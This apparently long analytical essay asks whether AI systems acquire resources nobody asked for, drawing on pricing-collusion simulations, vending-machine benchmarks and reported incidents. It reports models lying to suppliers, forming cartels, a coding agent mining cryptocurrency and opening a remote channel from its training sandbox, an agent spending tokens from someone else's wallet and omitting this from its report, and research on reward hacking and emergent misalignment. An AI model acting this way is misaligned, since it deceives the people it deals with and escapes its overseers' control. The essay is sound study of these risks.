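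When the agents could only drop fruit or give it away, two of them could still have traded by each handing over a fruit, and both would have been better off. But the agent that went first would give up fruit it could have eaten, and would gain nothing unless the other reciprocated. The agents briefly tried dropping and giving away fruit, then stopped.

Johanson and colleagues connect this to a basic limit of reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a behaviour only after some rough version of it has occurred. If an agent picks among 28 moves at random, the chance that its next $k$ moves follow one particular sequence is

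$$\left(\frac{1}{28}\right)^k.$$

The chance of making the right moves at random is 1 in 784 for a two-move sequence, but about 1 in $3 \times 10^{14}$ for a ten-move sequence. The sixteen agents in an experiment took a total of about $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ steps, so we wouldn't expect the ten-move sequence to occur even once. Real agents don't act at random for long, and several sequences may lead to the same result, but the calculation shows why the number of steps in a deal matters. An order that needs a login, a form and a supplier's reply is much harder to discover than one that needs a single click.

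The offers in Fruit Market removed most of those steps. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes them as designed by humans and carried out by the environment. The agents learned when to trade and at what price, but they did not have to invent trading itself.

In *History Matters* (2026), adding a move that transferred money led two simple learning agents to help each other. Each had ten chances per episode to help the other. Without the transfer move, neither agent helped after 5,000 episodes of training. When the experimenters added the move and trained the agents again, agent B learned to pay agent A one unit on A's turns, and both agents helped at every opportunity.

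Designers can deliberately train a system to bargain, but it may bargain poorly when conditions change. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a negotiator that learned from one-to-one negotiations. When rival agents competed with it for scarce demand, the share of negotiations in which it found a partner fell sharply. A second version, trained against rivals, avoided this problem but failed because some of its inputs in use differed from those in training.

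### Pricing algorithms that stop competing

A seller can also acquire money by charging more, and this works better if its competitors do the same. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that repeatedly set prices in the same market. Each firm used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with one number for every combination of situation and move. The situation $s$ was the recent prices, the move $a$ was the firm's next price, and the reward $r$ was its profit. After each round, Q-learning updates the table by

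$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets how fast the firm learns, and $\delta$ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round.

The firms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to charge *supracompetitive* prices, meaning prices above the level at which no firm could gain by changing its own price alone in a single round. Calvano and colleagues found that the firms kept prices high by punishing price cuts. If one firm cut its price, the other cut its own for a while and then gradually raised it again. The result held when the researchers varied the number of firms, their costs and demand.

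A small example shows why punishment could work. Suppose two firms earn 10 each when both charge a high price and 6 each when both charge a low one, and a firm that undercuts the other earns 14 for one round. If two rounds of low prices follow before both firms go back up, the undercutter gains 4 once and loses 4 twice. Undercutting doesn't pay if

$$4\delta + 4\delta^2 > 4,$$

which is true when $\delta$ is above about 0.62.

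The firms here are rewarded for profit, so the extra money isn't an instrumental goal. They learned to obtain their rival's restraint as a means to profit, and if the punishment explanation is right, they did so with something like a threat.

That story now looks doubtful. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeats the simulation and again finds high prices. It also confirms that cutting the price for one round is unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when the researchers froze one firm's strategy and calculated the best response to it, that response raised the other firm's profit by 17.5 percent on average. The punishment was too weak to deter a competent rival. Prices stayed high because the learners never tried the more profitable sequence of prices, much as the fruit farmers never discovered gifts. Coordination also fell by 80 percent when the researchers paired frozen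 firms from separate training runs. The firms seem to have learned a habit that worked with one partner rather than a general ability to collude.

Other theoretical work supports this. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms have a positive probability of settling permanently on prices above the competitive level, and that tests which look for punishment can miss this. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses algorithms that reached high prices with too little memory to carry out a threat. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes genuine collusion from a spurious kind that results from how the algorithms explore, and from "spontaneous coupling", in which two learners become statistically linked. Customers pay more in all three cases, but only genuine collusion would be evidence that a narrow system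 had learned strategy.

The results also depend on how the agents learn and what information they have. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rated the evidence from Calvano's simulations as only weakly positive. It describes an experiment in which a faster learner, which used a neural network instead of the table, exploited a Q-learner rather than colluding with it. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), two trading agents avoided some of the losses from competing with each other only when they could use the history of the episode, not just the current price. This is an example of the knowledge condition, since an agent can't respond to a rival's past behaviour without a record of it.

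Researchers have recently run similar tests on language models, which don't start from scratch but can be trained further with the same kind of reward. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), small language models learned market games by playing against copies of themselves. The researchers let one model see its rival's orders, made the games longer and gave future profit more weight, all of which should make punishment easier to learn. The model still ended up close to the competitive outcome. It was small and its games lasted only 32 rounds, so larger models might do better, but rewarding profit doesn't automatically produce a cartel.

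### Petrol stations

Results from simulated firms may not hold in real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour suddenly changed in ways typical of an algorithm. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

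Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a station that expected its margins to rise might be more willing to buy it. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station, since a headquarters decision should depend less on conditions in one town. They found that the software raised margins only for stations with a competitor nearby. Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it.

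Better demand prediction alone can't easily explain this pattern, because it should also benefit a station without competitors. The pattern fits the idea that the software weakens competition. But we can't tell from the prices how the software worked, and its designers may have built in a rule for following a rival's price. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), the same economists say that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. So the study is fairly good evidence of how the software affected prices, but much weaker evidence that any system taught itself to collude.

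*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning, which most of the simulations use, is particularly widespread in real pricing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) makes a similar criticism and mentions a study in which collusion broke down when the trained policies were moved to a different market. High prices can also have other causes. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Brown and MacKay showed that prices rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology. *Learning to Charge More* describes the *Topkins* case in the United States, in which people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to enforce the agreement, so the collusion did not emerge from the algorithms.

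### What a fixed set of moves rules out

In all these experiments, the designers gave the agents the actions they needed before training began. The hiders could grab boxes, the farmers could make offers, and the firms could only set a price. Through competition and scarcity, the agents learned to use these actions in ways nobody had planned, but the studies don't report any agent that added to its own set of actions or acquired anything outside its task environment.

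It would be a mistake to treat this as strong evidence that such systems don't tend to acquire things. A hider has no way to rent a computer, so it will fail to rent one whether or not it would benefit from doing so. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first, and here both predict the same thing:

$$\frac{P(\text{no acquisition} \mid \text{would acquire if able})}{P(\text{no acquisition} \mid \text{would not})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1.$$

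The failures inside an environment are more informative. The farmers who could give fruit away had both an incentive to trade and actions that allowed it. They failed because they did not know that a gift might bring one in return, and they were very unlikely to discover this by random trial. This counts against the view that any learner with an incentive will eventually find a way to get what it needs. It hardly affects the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom, who were writing about systems that can already plan. Carlsmith likewise restricts his hypothesis about power to suitably strategic and intelligent agents, which excludes farmers that can discover trade only by chance.

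*Institutional AI* (2026) reports that a systematic review found no clear cases of fully intentional power-seeking in the systems of the time. It suggests that this was probably because those systems were too unsophisticated, rather than because the theory was wrong. That may well be true of agents trained from scratch, but the same explanation could be given for any negative result. For a fairer test, researchers would state in advance what a system must be able to do before the theory predicts that it will acquire resources. For the scheduler, they could add a simulated purchasing system to its training and vary the number of steps an order takes. If it didn't learn to order wire even when one click would fill the racks, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that trained systems learn to seek useful resources.

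The action space also limits a system less than it seems to, because a permitted move can have effects its designers didn't foresee. Box surfing used only the ordinary moves for walking and grabbing. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders run away from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents exploit errors in the simulated physics. These effects stayed inside the simulation, but a factory's software connects to other systems. Suppose the scheduler can set next week's planned output for each machine, and the plant's purchasing program orders wire to match the plan. If the scheduler trains with that program connected, it may learn that planning more output fills the racks. It would then be acquiring wire with real money, although buying isn't one of its moves.

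## Experiments with general-purpose models given one narrow job

The scheduler that inflates its production plan has to learn by accident that a bigger plan brings more wire. A general-purpose model probably wouldn't have to. Its enormous body of training text includes price lists, advice on haggling and complaints about late deliveries, so it has knowledge of what a supplier is before anyone gives it a job. It therefore starts out meeting one of the four conditions, knowledge, and part of another, skill.

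This makes a large difference to what a system can find. A fruit farmer trying moves at random had almost no chance of hitting on a ten-step deal. Suppose a language model picks a suitable next step 90 percent of the time, because it has read how people place orders. It then completes ten steps with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

on its first attempt, with no reward to guide it. So if such a model buys wire in an experiment, we can't conclude that the job taught it to buy.

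In some experiments, researchers measure these models' capability by telling a model to make money or gather materials and recording how much it gets. Other experiments measure propensity, and a few partly measure both, because the researchers set the goal and let the model choose its methods.

### Running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built a simulated vending machine business to find out whether a language model could stick to a simple job for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version. The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them, and another language model writes their replies using real information about each firm. To buy anything, the model being tested has to send an email with the products, quantities, delivery address and an account to charge. It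 tells a second agent to stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, the day of the week and the weather.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, counting cash and unsold stock. One person who had never seen the task finished with $844 after five hours. In its best run, Sonnet kept track of its bestsellers and identified its higher weekend sales. In its shortest, it acted as though an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, announced that the business was closed, and tried to contact the FBI when it was still charged the daily fee. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when a model's memory filled up.

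Long jobs are unforgiving of such mistakes. A year in the later version of the test takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If each message had one chance in a thousand of causing an error the model never recovered from, it would get through 3,000 messages with probability

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

A model could therefore write excellent emails to suppliers and still be a hopeless shopkeeper.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version in which the job lasts a simulated year and the only score is the final bank balance. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515. The most successful models used their tools steadily all year and got good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Unlike the fruit farmers, these models haggle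 by email from the first day.

The models are still some way from the best a person could do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year. This is about four times Astra's balance, though the estimate could be well off. Weaker models often trust the wrong people. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before getting the details of its order, and then found that the supplier had gone out of business.

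Prior knowledge of a test can also hurt a model's performance. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) recounts a post in which Andon Labs said that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized this test and remembered the paper about it, including that the simulation gives each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It was partly right, but it placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and came twelfth.

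Managing many machines is harder. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put one model in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 1,372 products to choose from, a shared warehouse and a charge for each day's visit to a machine. They compared five recent models with a simple program that sets stock levels by standard inventory formulas and tries out small price changes. Starting from 40,000 yuan, the program finished with net assets of about 211,000. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, but the other four models did worse than the program, averaging between 92,000 and 148,000.

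The models made mundane mistakes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine. GLM-5.3-Flash requested stock that the warehouse didn't have, corrected the request, and repeated the original one five days later. Every run made a profit, but in 13 of the 15, assets grew more slowly towards the end than near the start, so the models don't seem to have learned much from running the business.

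The program that beat four of the general-purpose models is a narrow optimiser that cannot process language. But AutoVend has fixed purchase costs and no suppliers to haggle with, so it doesn't test negotiation, the skill that a general-purpose model would most obviously add.

### A real shop and a simulated factory

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, as a preliminary test of AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources". In the experiment, called Project Vend, the model was named Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with real customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and acted as its wholesaler.

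Claudius lost money, although it quickly found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it far too willing to agree to requests. If so, Claudius had a tendency that worked against acquiring resources, even though that was its job.

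Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, with newer models, customer records, a web browser and a rule that Claudius must research prices before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic hadn't trained any of the models to be shopkeepers, so whatever they knew about running a shop came from their general training. But we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions changed too, and staff grew tired of asking for discounts. Claudius also couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

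AI agents have done less well with bigger businesses. In April 2026, Andon Labs put them in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), both were still losing money that September, partly because of high rents and staff wages.

Of these tests, the one most like running a paperclip plant uses Factorio, a computer game about building factories. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tested language models on 24 set tasks with fixed resources, and on an open game in which they had to build the largest factory they could. The models were promising over short stretches but had trouble with spatial reasoning and with working out why something had failed. In the open game they discovered that electric drills speed up growth, but they couldn't automate anything as complicated as making electronic circuits.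 Models have become much better at other long tasks since these results came out in March 2025, so the results probably understate what a current model could do.

In the vending machines, the office shop and the open Factorio game, acquiring resources is part of the assigned job. The experimenters give the model an incentive by telling it to make money or build a bigger factory, and they give it access through tools. A good score shows that the model has the knowledge and skill. Unlike Gans's paperclip AI, GPT-6 Astra could turn $500 into about $15,000 without first giving up any production to learn how.

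### What models do when money is the goal

In Vending-Bench 2, the model is told that only its bank balance counts and can choose how to increase it, so its methods are some evidence of what it tends to do. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

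These examples come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its working memory or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This seems a fair standard, since models often misremember prices.

Andon Labs also runs an arena version, where several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Unlike the pricing algorithms of the simulated firms, a language model has been trained on text about cartels and can propose one to its competitors by email.

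Some models went beyond retail. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes Claude Opus 4.6 selling chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors desperate for stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes a plan by Claude Fable 5 to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate his prices. Nobody had told either model to become a wholesaler or control a rival. Each had a narrow job with an open-ended goal and found a wider set of methods for it, without any training on vending machines that we know of. This is fairly good evidence for instrumental convergence in systems that can already plan.

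But the models that earned the most were not consistently the worst behaved:

| Model | Average balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
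| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

Astra is good at acquiring resources but does not rank near the bottom for honesty, so the propensity to take things does not seem to grow automatically with the ability to get them. Conduct also changes a lot between successive models from one developer. Opus 5 colluded in every arena game, while Opus 5.5 never did. Earlier, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports, Opus 4.8 no longer used most of its predecessors' deceptive practices. These comparisons rest on a handful of runs per model, but they suggest that training considerably affects which methods a model will use.

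Lies told in a simulation don't prove that a model would lie in a live business, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* points out. The instructions also make money the only measure of success, so a model may treat lying as part of the game, as honest people do when they bluff at cards. A model that suspects a test, as Fable 5.2 did, might lie more freely because it thinks nobody will be hurt, or behave better because it thinks somebody is watching. We don't know which effect is larger.

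Real vending machines avoid this problem, but so far they offer an agent little to gain. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes monitoring for deception and power-seeking across seven machines with total sales of just over $14,000.

### Taking more than the job needs

Vending-Bench can't show whether a model takes more than it needs, because every extra dollar improves the score. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) approaches the question more directly. It compares language models trained in different ways. Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Developers of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, also reward the model directly for reaching correct results. The paper introduces a set of test tasks, InstrumentalEval, to check the hypothesis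 that this direct reward makes a model more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In the initial experiments, a model told to make money sometimes went on to try to copy itself.

Answering a question about making money doesn't require a copy of a model, so this looks like an instrumental goal that the model came up with. But a difference in behaviour between a reasoning model and an ordinary chatbot may not come from the reward at all. A reasoning model also usually writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which gives it more opportunity to think of unusual plans.

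The prompts may also suggest the behaviour. If a prompt tells a model to make as much money as possible and mentions a spare server, copying itself there is the obvious way to continue the story. The model's training data contains many stories about runaway AI, very likely including the paperclip maximiser. This knowledge helps the model but makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that is continuing a familiar plot can give the same answer as one that has worked out that a second copy would be useful.

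Experimenters could separate these explanations by keeping the temptation and changing whether it helps. Suppose a factory controller needs exactly four more tonnes of wire and can reserve as much as it likes from the other plant's stock. In half the trials, some of the wire in the racks may be defective, so a surplus would be useful insurance. In the other half, all of it is sound and the plant closes at the end of the week. Let $a$ be the share of useful-surplus trials in which the controller takes more than four tonnes, and $b$ the share of useless-surplus trials. The difference

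$$a - b$$

is a measure of how much the usefulness of the wire affects what the controller takes. If it takes too much in 30 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second, most of the excess has some other cause, such as carelessness or a prompt that makes taking wire sound expected.

A case from AutoVend shows why $b$ is necessary. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse and none had sold for weeks. The order was part of a bundle of 21 products that Kimi had bought six times, and the surplus did not improve its score. Kimi had probably repeated an old order without checking, but someone who only counted purchases might mistake this for hoarding.

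Claudius once tried to acquire labor without the authority to do so. When an employee reported shoplifting, it asked that employee to become its security officer and began to negotiate an hourly wage. The offer made some sense as a way to protect the shop's stock, so Claudius had an instrumental reason for it. But unlike the robot in Omohundro's argument, it backed off as soon as another employee pointed out that it wasn't allowed to hire anyone.

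The vending runs of 2026 are stronger evidence than Claudius's offer because the models kept goods they hadn't paid for and sought control over rivals without anyone suggesting it. But both actions could raise the balance, so the runs show that a model may use improper means to reach an open-ended goal. They don't show whether it would take wire that its job didn't call for.

### What narrow training adds

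Anthropic didn't train Claudius specifically for the shop. A factory owner might train a model further on the plant's own schedules, which developers call *fine-tuning*. This narrow training can change the model's behavior in situations that nobody checked.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. When they then asked the model selected questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. The effect disappeared when the assistant in the training examples still wrote insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

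GPT-4o could already write a hostile sentence if asked, and the 6,000 pieces of bad code didn't teach it how. So the experiment is about the model's propensities far more than its skills. The security-class result suggests that the model learned something from the code about what sort of assistant it was supposed to be, and applied this elsewhere.

Ordinary production schedules shouldn't have this effect, since they contain nothing malicious. Training with rewards is more worrying. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied models at Anthropic that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. These models also became more likely to sabotage work and to cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, cheating mostly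 stopped leading to other bad conduct. A factory controller that learned to earn reward by fooling the box counter might also become more willing to misbehave in other ways, such as diverting another plant's wire. Neither experiment measured whether models acquired resources, so for the factory this remains a guess.

Whether narrow training also improves skills outside the task is a separate question. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models become good at what they practise, and that nobody has convincingly shown that reinforcement learning carries over to much else. He points to a company that makes training tasks for AI developers, where one engineer might spend a week fixing a single failure. He suggests that developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time if training in one field improved ability everywhere. This is reasonable evidence about what developers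 expect, but it isn't an experiment.

The experiments give Reed some support. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's performance on other kinds of task, while fine-tuning on worked answers often made it lose general abilities.

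*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) found that whether reinforcement learning in one field improves a model's performance in another also depends on the second field. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained in other fields, but they needed direct practice to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables. The researchers link this difference to how often each kind of material appears in the text a model first learns from.

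Another possibility is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use skills that it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in their title *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that trained models were better when they had only one try at a problem, but that the original models caught up and overtook them when both had a great many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ tries is

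$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each try has a better than 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If training raised the 5 percent to 60, anyone who watched single attempts would think the model had learned a new skill, although it could already find the solution. Similarly, a model in a factory might rarely use a particular method of getting wire, and training could make it use that method every week. Training would then have greatly changed the model's propensity to use the method while hardly changing its capability.

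Rising scores on Vending-Bench 2 do not settle the matter against Reed, because they could come from better general ability or from more practice at running shops. The score of xAI's best model rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7, but developers may now give their models such practice. StoreBench, one of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues list, is for training agents as well as testing them.

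Reed also makes an exception for jobs that people do in text, such as programming. He thinks language models are best at these because the training data contains the work itself as well as descriptions of it. He doubts that negotiation qualifies, because it has no public archive like the ones programmers have for code. But a firm's old emails with its suppliers are a private archive of this kind. If a plant fine-tunes a model only on schedules, the evidence from mathematics suggests that training it to copy old schedules might weaken its skill at haggling somewhat, while reinforcement learning would probably leave most of that skill in place.

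## Reported cases of agents acquiring resources nobody asked for

A model that runs a shop has to handle money, so it isn't very surprising when it seeks more. Developers have also reported agents that sought money or computing power when they were supposed to be writing code. One mined cryptocurrency on the hardware that was training it, and another paid a fee with tokens from a stranger's wallet.

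### Mining on the training servers

ROME is an open-source coding agent built on one of Alibaba's Qwen language models. Its developers, the ROCK, ROLL, iFlow and DT joint team, describe its training in *Let It Flow* (2025). ROME practised on software tasks such as fixing a bug, with automatic tests of the results. It worked inside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of a computer where a program's mistakes shouldn't harm anything else.

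Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do large amounts of calculation to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs.

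The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic always occurred during episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that ROME had started the steps that led to it. In one episode, ROME also opened a remote-access channel to a computer outside the cloud.

ROME acquired computing power by using some of the graphics processors the team had set aside for training to mine cryptocurrency. This raised the team's costs and left less capacity for training. According to *Let It Flow*, no prompt had asked for mining, and ROME didn't need it to complete its tasks. The team responded by collecting examples of jobs with hidden security risks, along with solutions that avoided those risks, for use in later training.

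The team says it analysed the unsafe behaviour statistically across all its logs, but its account of the mining sorts the problems into three categories and gives no counts. The account also omits which job ROME was doing at the time, how many episodes involved mining, how much computing power the mining used, whether it produced any coins, and who would have received them. It quotes none of the logs, so readers have to rely on the team's interpretation of them.

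### Tokens from someone else's wallet

The other case happened on 26 June 2026, while OpenAI was training an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family. The model had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes the instruction that caused the trouble, which was to replace placeholder addresses with working *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain. The contracts were for Sepolia, a network where developers test applications for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Putting a contract on Sepolia requires a fee in test tokens, which have no market value.

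Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that the assignment allowed the model to set up new contracts if it couldn't find existing ones. But OpenAI had not given it a wallet with tokens in it, or permission to spend from an account it found itself, according to the company's incident report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The model was in much the same position as a factory controller with an order to fill and nothing in stock.

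The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that an agent that had a fee to pay first tried to get free test tokens. When that failed, it wrote a script that checked 362 addresses, found an account it could unlock with enough funds, and paid the fee from that account. According to the article, OpenAI classifies the episode as unauthorised use of another party's wallet.

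OpenAI also published parts of the model's reasoning. The excerpts that Protos reproduces include the question of whether using the funds is ethical, followed by the conclusions that they are "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia tokens are valueless. The model then uses the funds. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the model had just failed to get any tokens for free, so another developer might have missed them even though they had no price.

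The model's final answer reported the finished work but left out where the tokens had come from. Engadget describes this as hiding the act. The omission is on record, but intent is harder to establish because the published excerpts contain no plan to deceive anyone. A Tom's Hardware reporter suggests that the model may have treated the payment as needing no further explanation once it had justified it to itself.

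OpenAI found the case 91 days later, on 25 September, after expanding its internal monitoring that month. It has since restricted internet access and set up alerts for security staff. Its report redacts the amount spent, the wallet's address and the details that gave access to it, and nobody has identified the wallet's owner. The redactions are sensible, since the account may still be exposed. But although payments on a blockchain are public, outsiders can't check this one without the address, so they have to rely on OpenAI's report.

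### Which of them looks like an instrumental goal

Acquiring the test tokens fits the idea of an instrumental goal well. The model needed to pay a fee, looked for a legitimate source of tokens, and took someone else's only when it found none. According to Protos, the wallet held just enough to cover the fee. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the model kept collecting tokens after it had paid.

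All four conditions were present. The fee gave the model an incentive, it knew what a wallet was, it could write the script, and it had a live internet connection. The model's propensity also mattered, because another model with the same means could have stopped after raising the same question about ethics and reported that it had run out of money.

This is good evidence that a model with a narrow job may take a resource it needs. It is much weaker evidence for the general drive to gather resources that Omohundro described, because a model with that drive would have had some reason to keep searching after it found the first wallet.

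An instrumental goal explains the mining poorly. The ROME team calls such events "instrumental side effects" of tool use, an odd phrase given that the tasks didn't require them. Coins could help an agent that could spend them, as Omohundro's chess robot could buy chess books. But ROME's tasks were short and ended in a code test, and it is hard to see what ROME could have bought to help it pass. An agent that wanted to become a better programmer would also have had a reason not to mine on the hardware used to train it.

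ROME may still have learned some broader goal that money would help it reach. The team has published no evidence of one, and there are several more ordinary explanations.

### Other explanations for the mining

ROME may have been imitating its training data. It started from a model trained on an enormous amount of text, and its developers trained it further on about 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of mostly programming material, and also on records of terminal sessions from developer forums. Instructions for setting up a miner are easy to find online, so ROME may have continued a familiar pattern of commands without having a goal that required the coins.

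Even a very weak tendency to do this would show up in training on a large scale. Suppose a model starts mining in one attempt out of 100,000. The team trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts, though not all of them need have been ROME's own. Over a million attempts of its own, the model would mine about ten times, and the chance that it never did so would be

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.00005.$$

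So a few episodes of mining are compatible with a model that almost never mines.

Random exploration and imitation are nearly the same explanation here, because a language model explores by sampling steps that its training text makes plausible.

A faulty reward is a less convincing explanation. The team warns that badly written tests can pass flawed solutions, and that an agent will then learn to exploit the tests instead of doing the work. But mining doesn't seem to help an agent pass even a badly written code test. Reward could have reinforced the mining by accident if ROME happened to mine during successful attempts, but then mining should have become more common as training continued. The team saw no clear pattern over time, which counts a little against accidental reinforcement, although we can't say how much without numbers.

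Outside interference deserves more attention than the team gives it, because malicious code could have reached the servers through ROME's own work. The team drew ROME's practice jobs from more than 20,000 public software projects, and such a project can contain a hidden miner that starts when somebody installs it. The logs would then show ROME starting a step that led to mining, as the team reports. Criminals who hijack cloud servers commonly install both a miner and a way to get back in, and ROME's episodes included mining and a remote-access channel. An ordinary intruder is unlikely, because the episodes happened while ROME was running code, and an intruder would have had no reason to wait for that.

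The team clearly knew about this risk, because it later built practice jobs with planted malicious files and faulty tools. Its account of the mining doesn't mention checking the original jobs for such files.

It would help a lot to know where the coins were meant to go. If the payment address came from a well-known tutorial, ROME was probably imitating it. If the address belonged to known malware, the job was probably contaminated. It would be much more worrying if ROME had created the address itself and tried to use it again in later episodes.

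These explanations change our view of the wallet case less. The model had probably learned from text that exposed accounts exist and how developers use them, which explains where it looked. But it began looking because it had run out of ways to pay.

A faulty reward might explain the model's incentive to take the tokens. If the task rewarded only working contracts, the model would have received no reward for honestly reporting that it had no tokens, and training would have strengthened whatever it did to get them. The press accounts don't describe how OpenAI scored the task. A reward of this kind would support the instrumental explanation, because the model would have taken the tokens in order to produce the working contracts that training rewarded.

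Tom's Hardware also suggests that the model probably didn't realise it was doing anything wrong, since it knew it was in a test environment. The published reasoning mentions that tokens on Sepolia, a practice network, have no value, but a model can know that and still believe that its user and the wallet's owner are real people.

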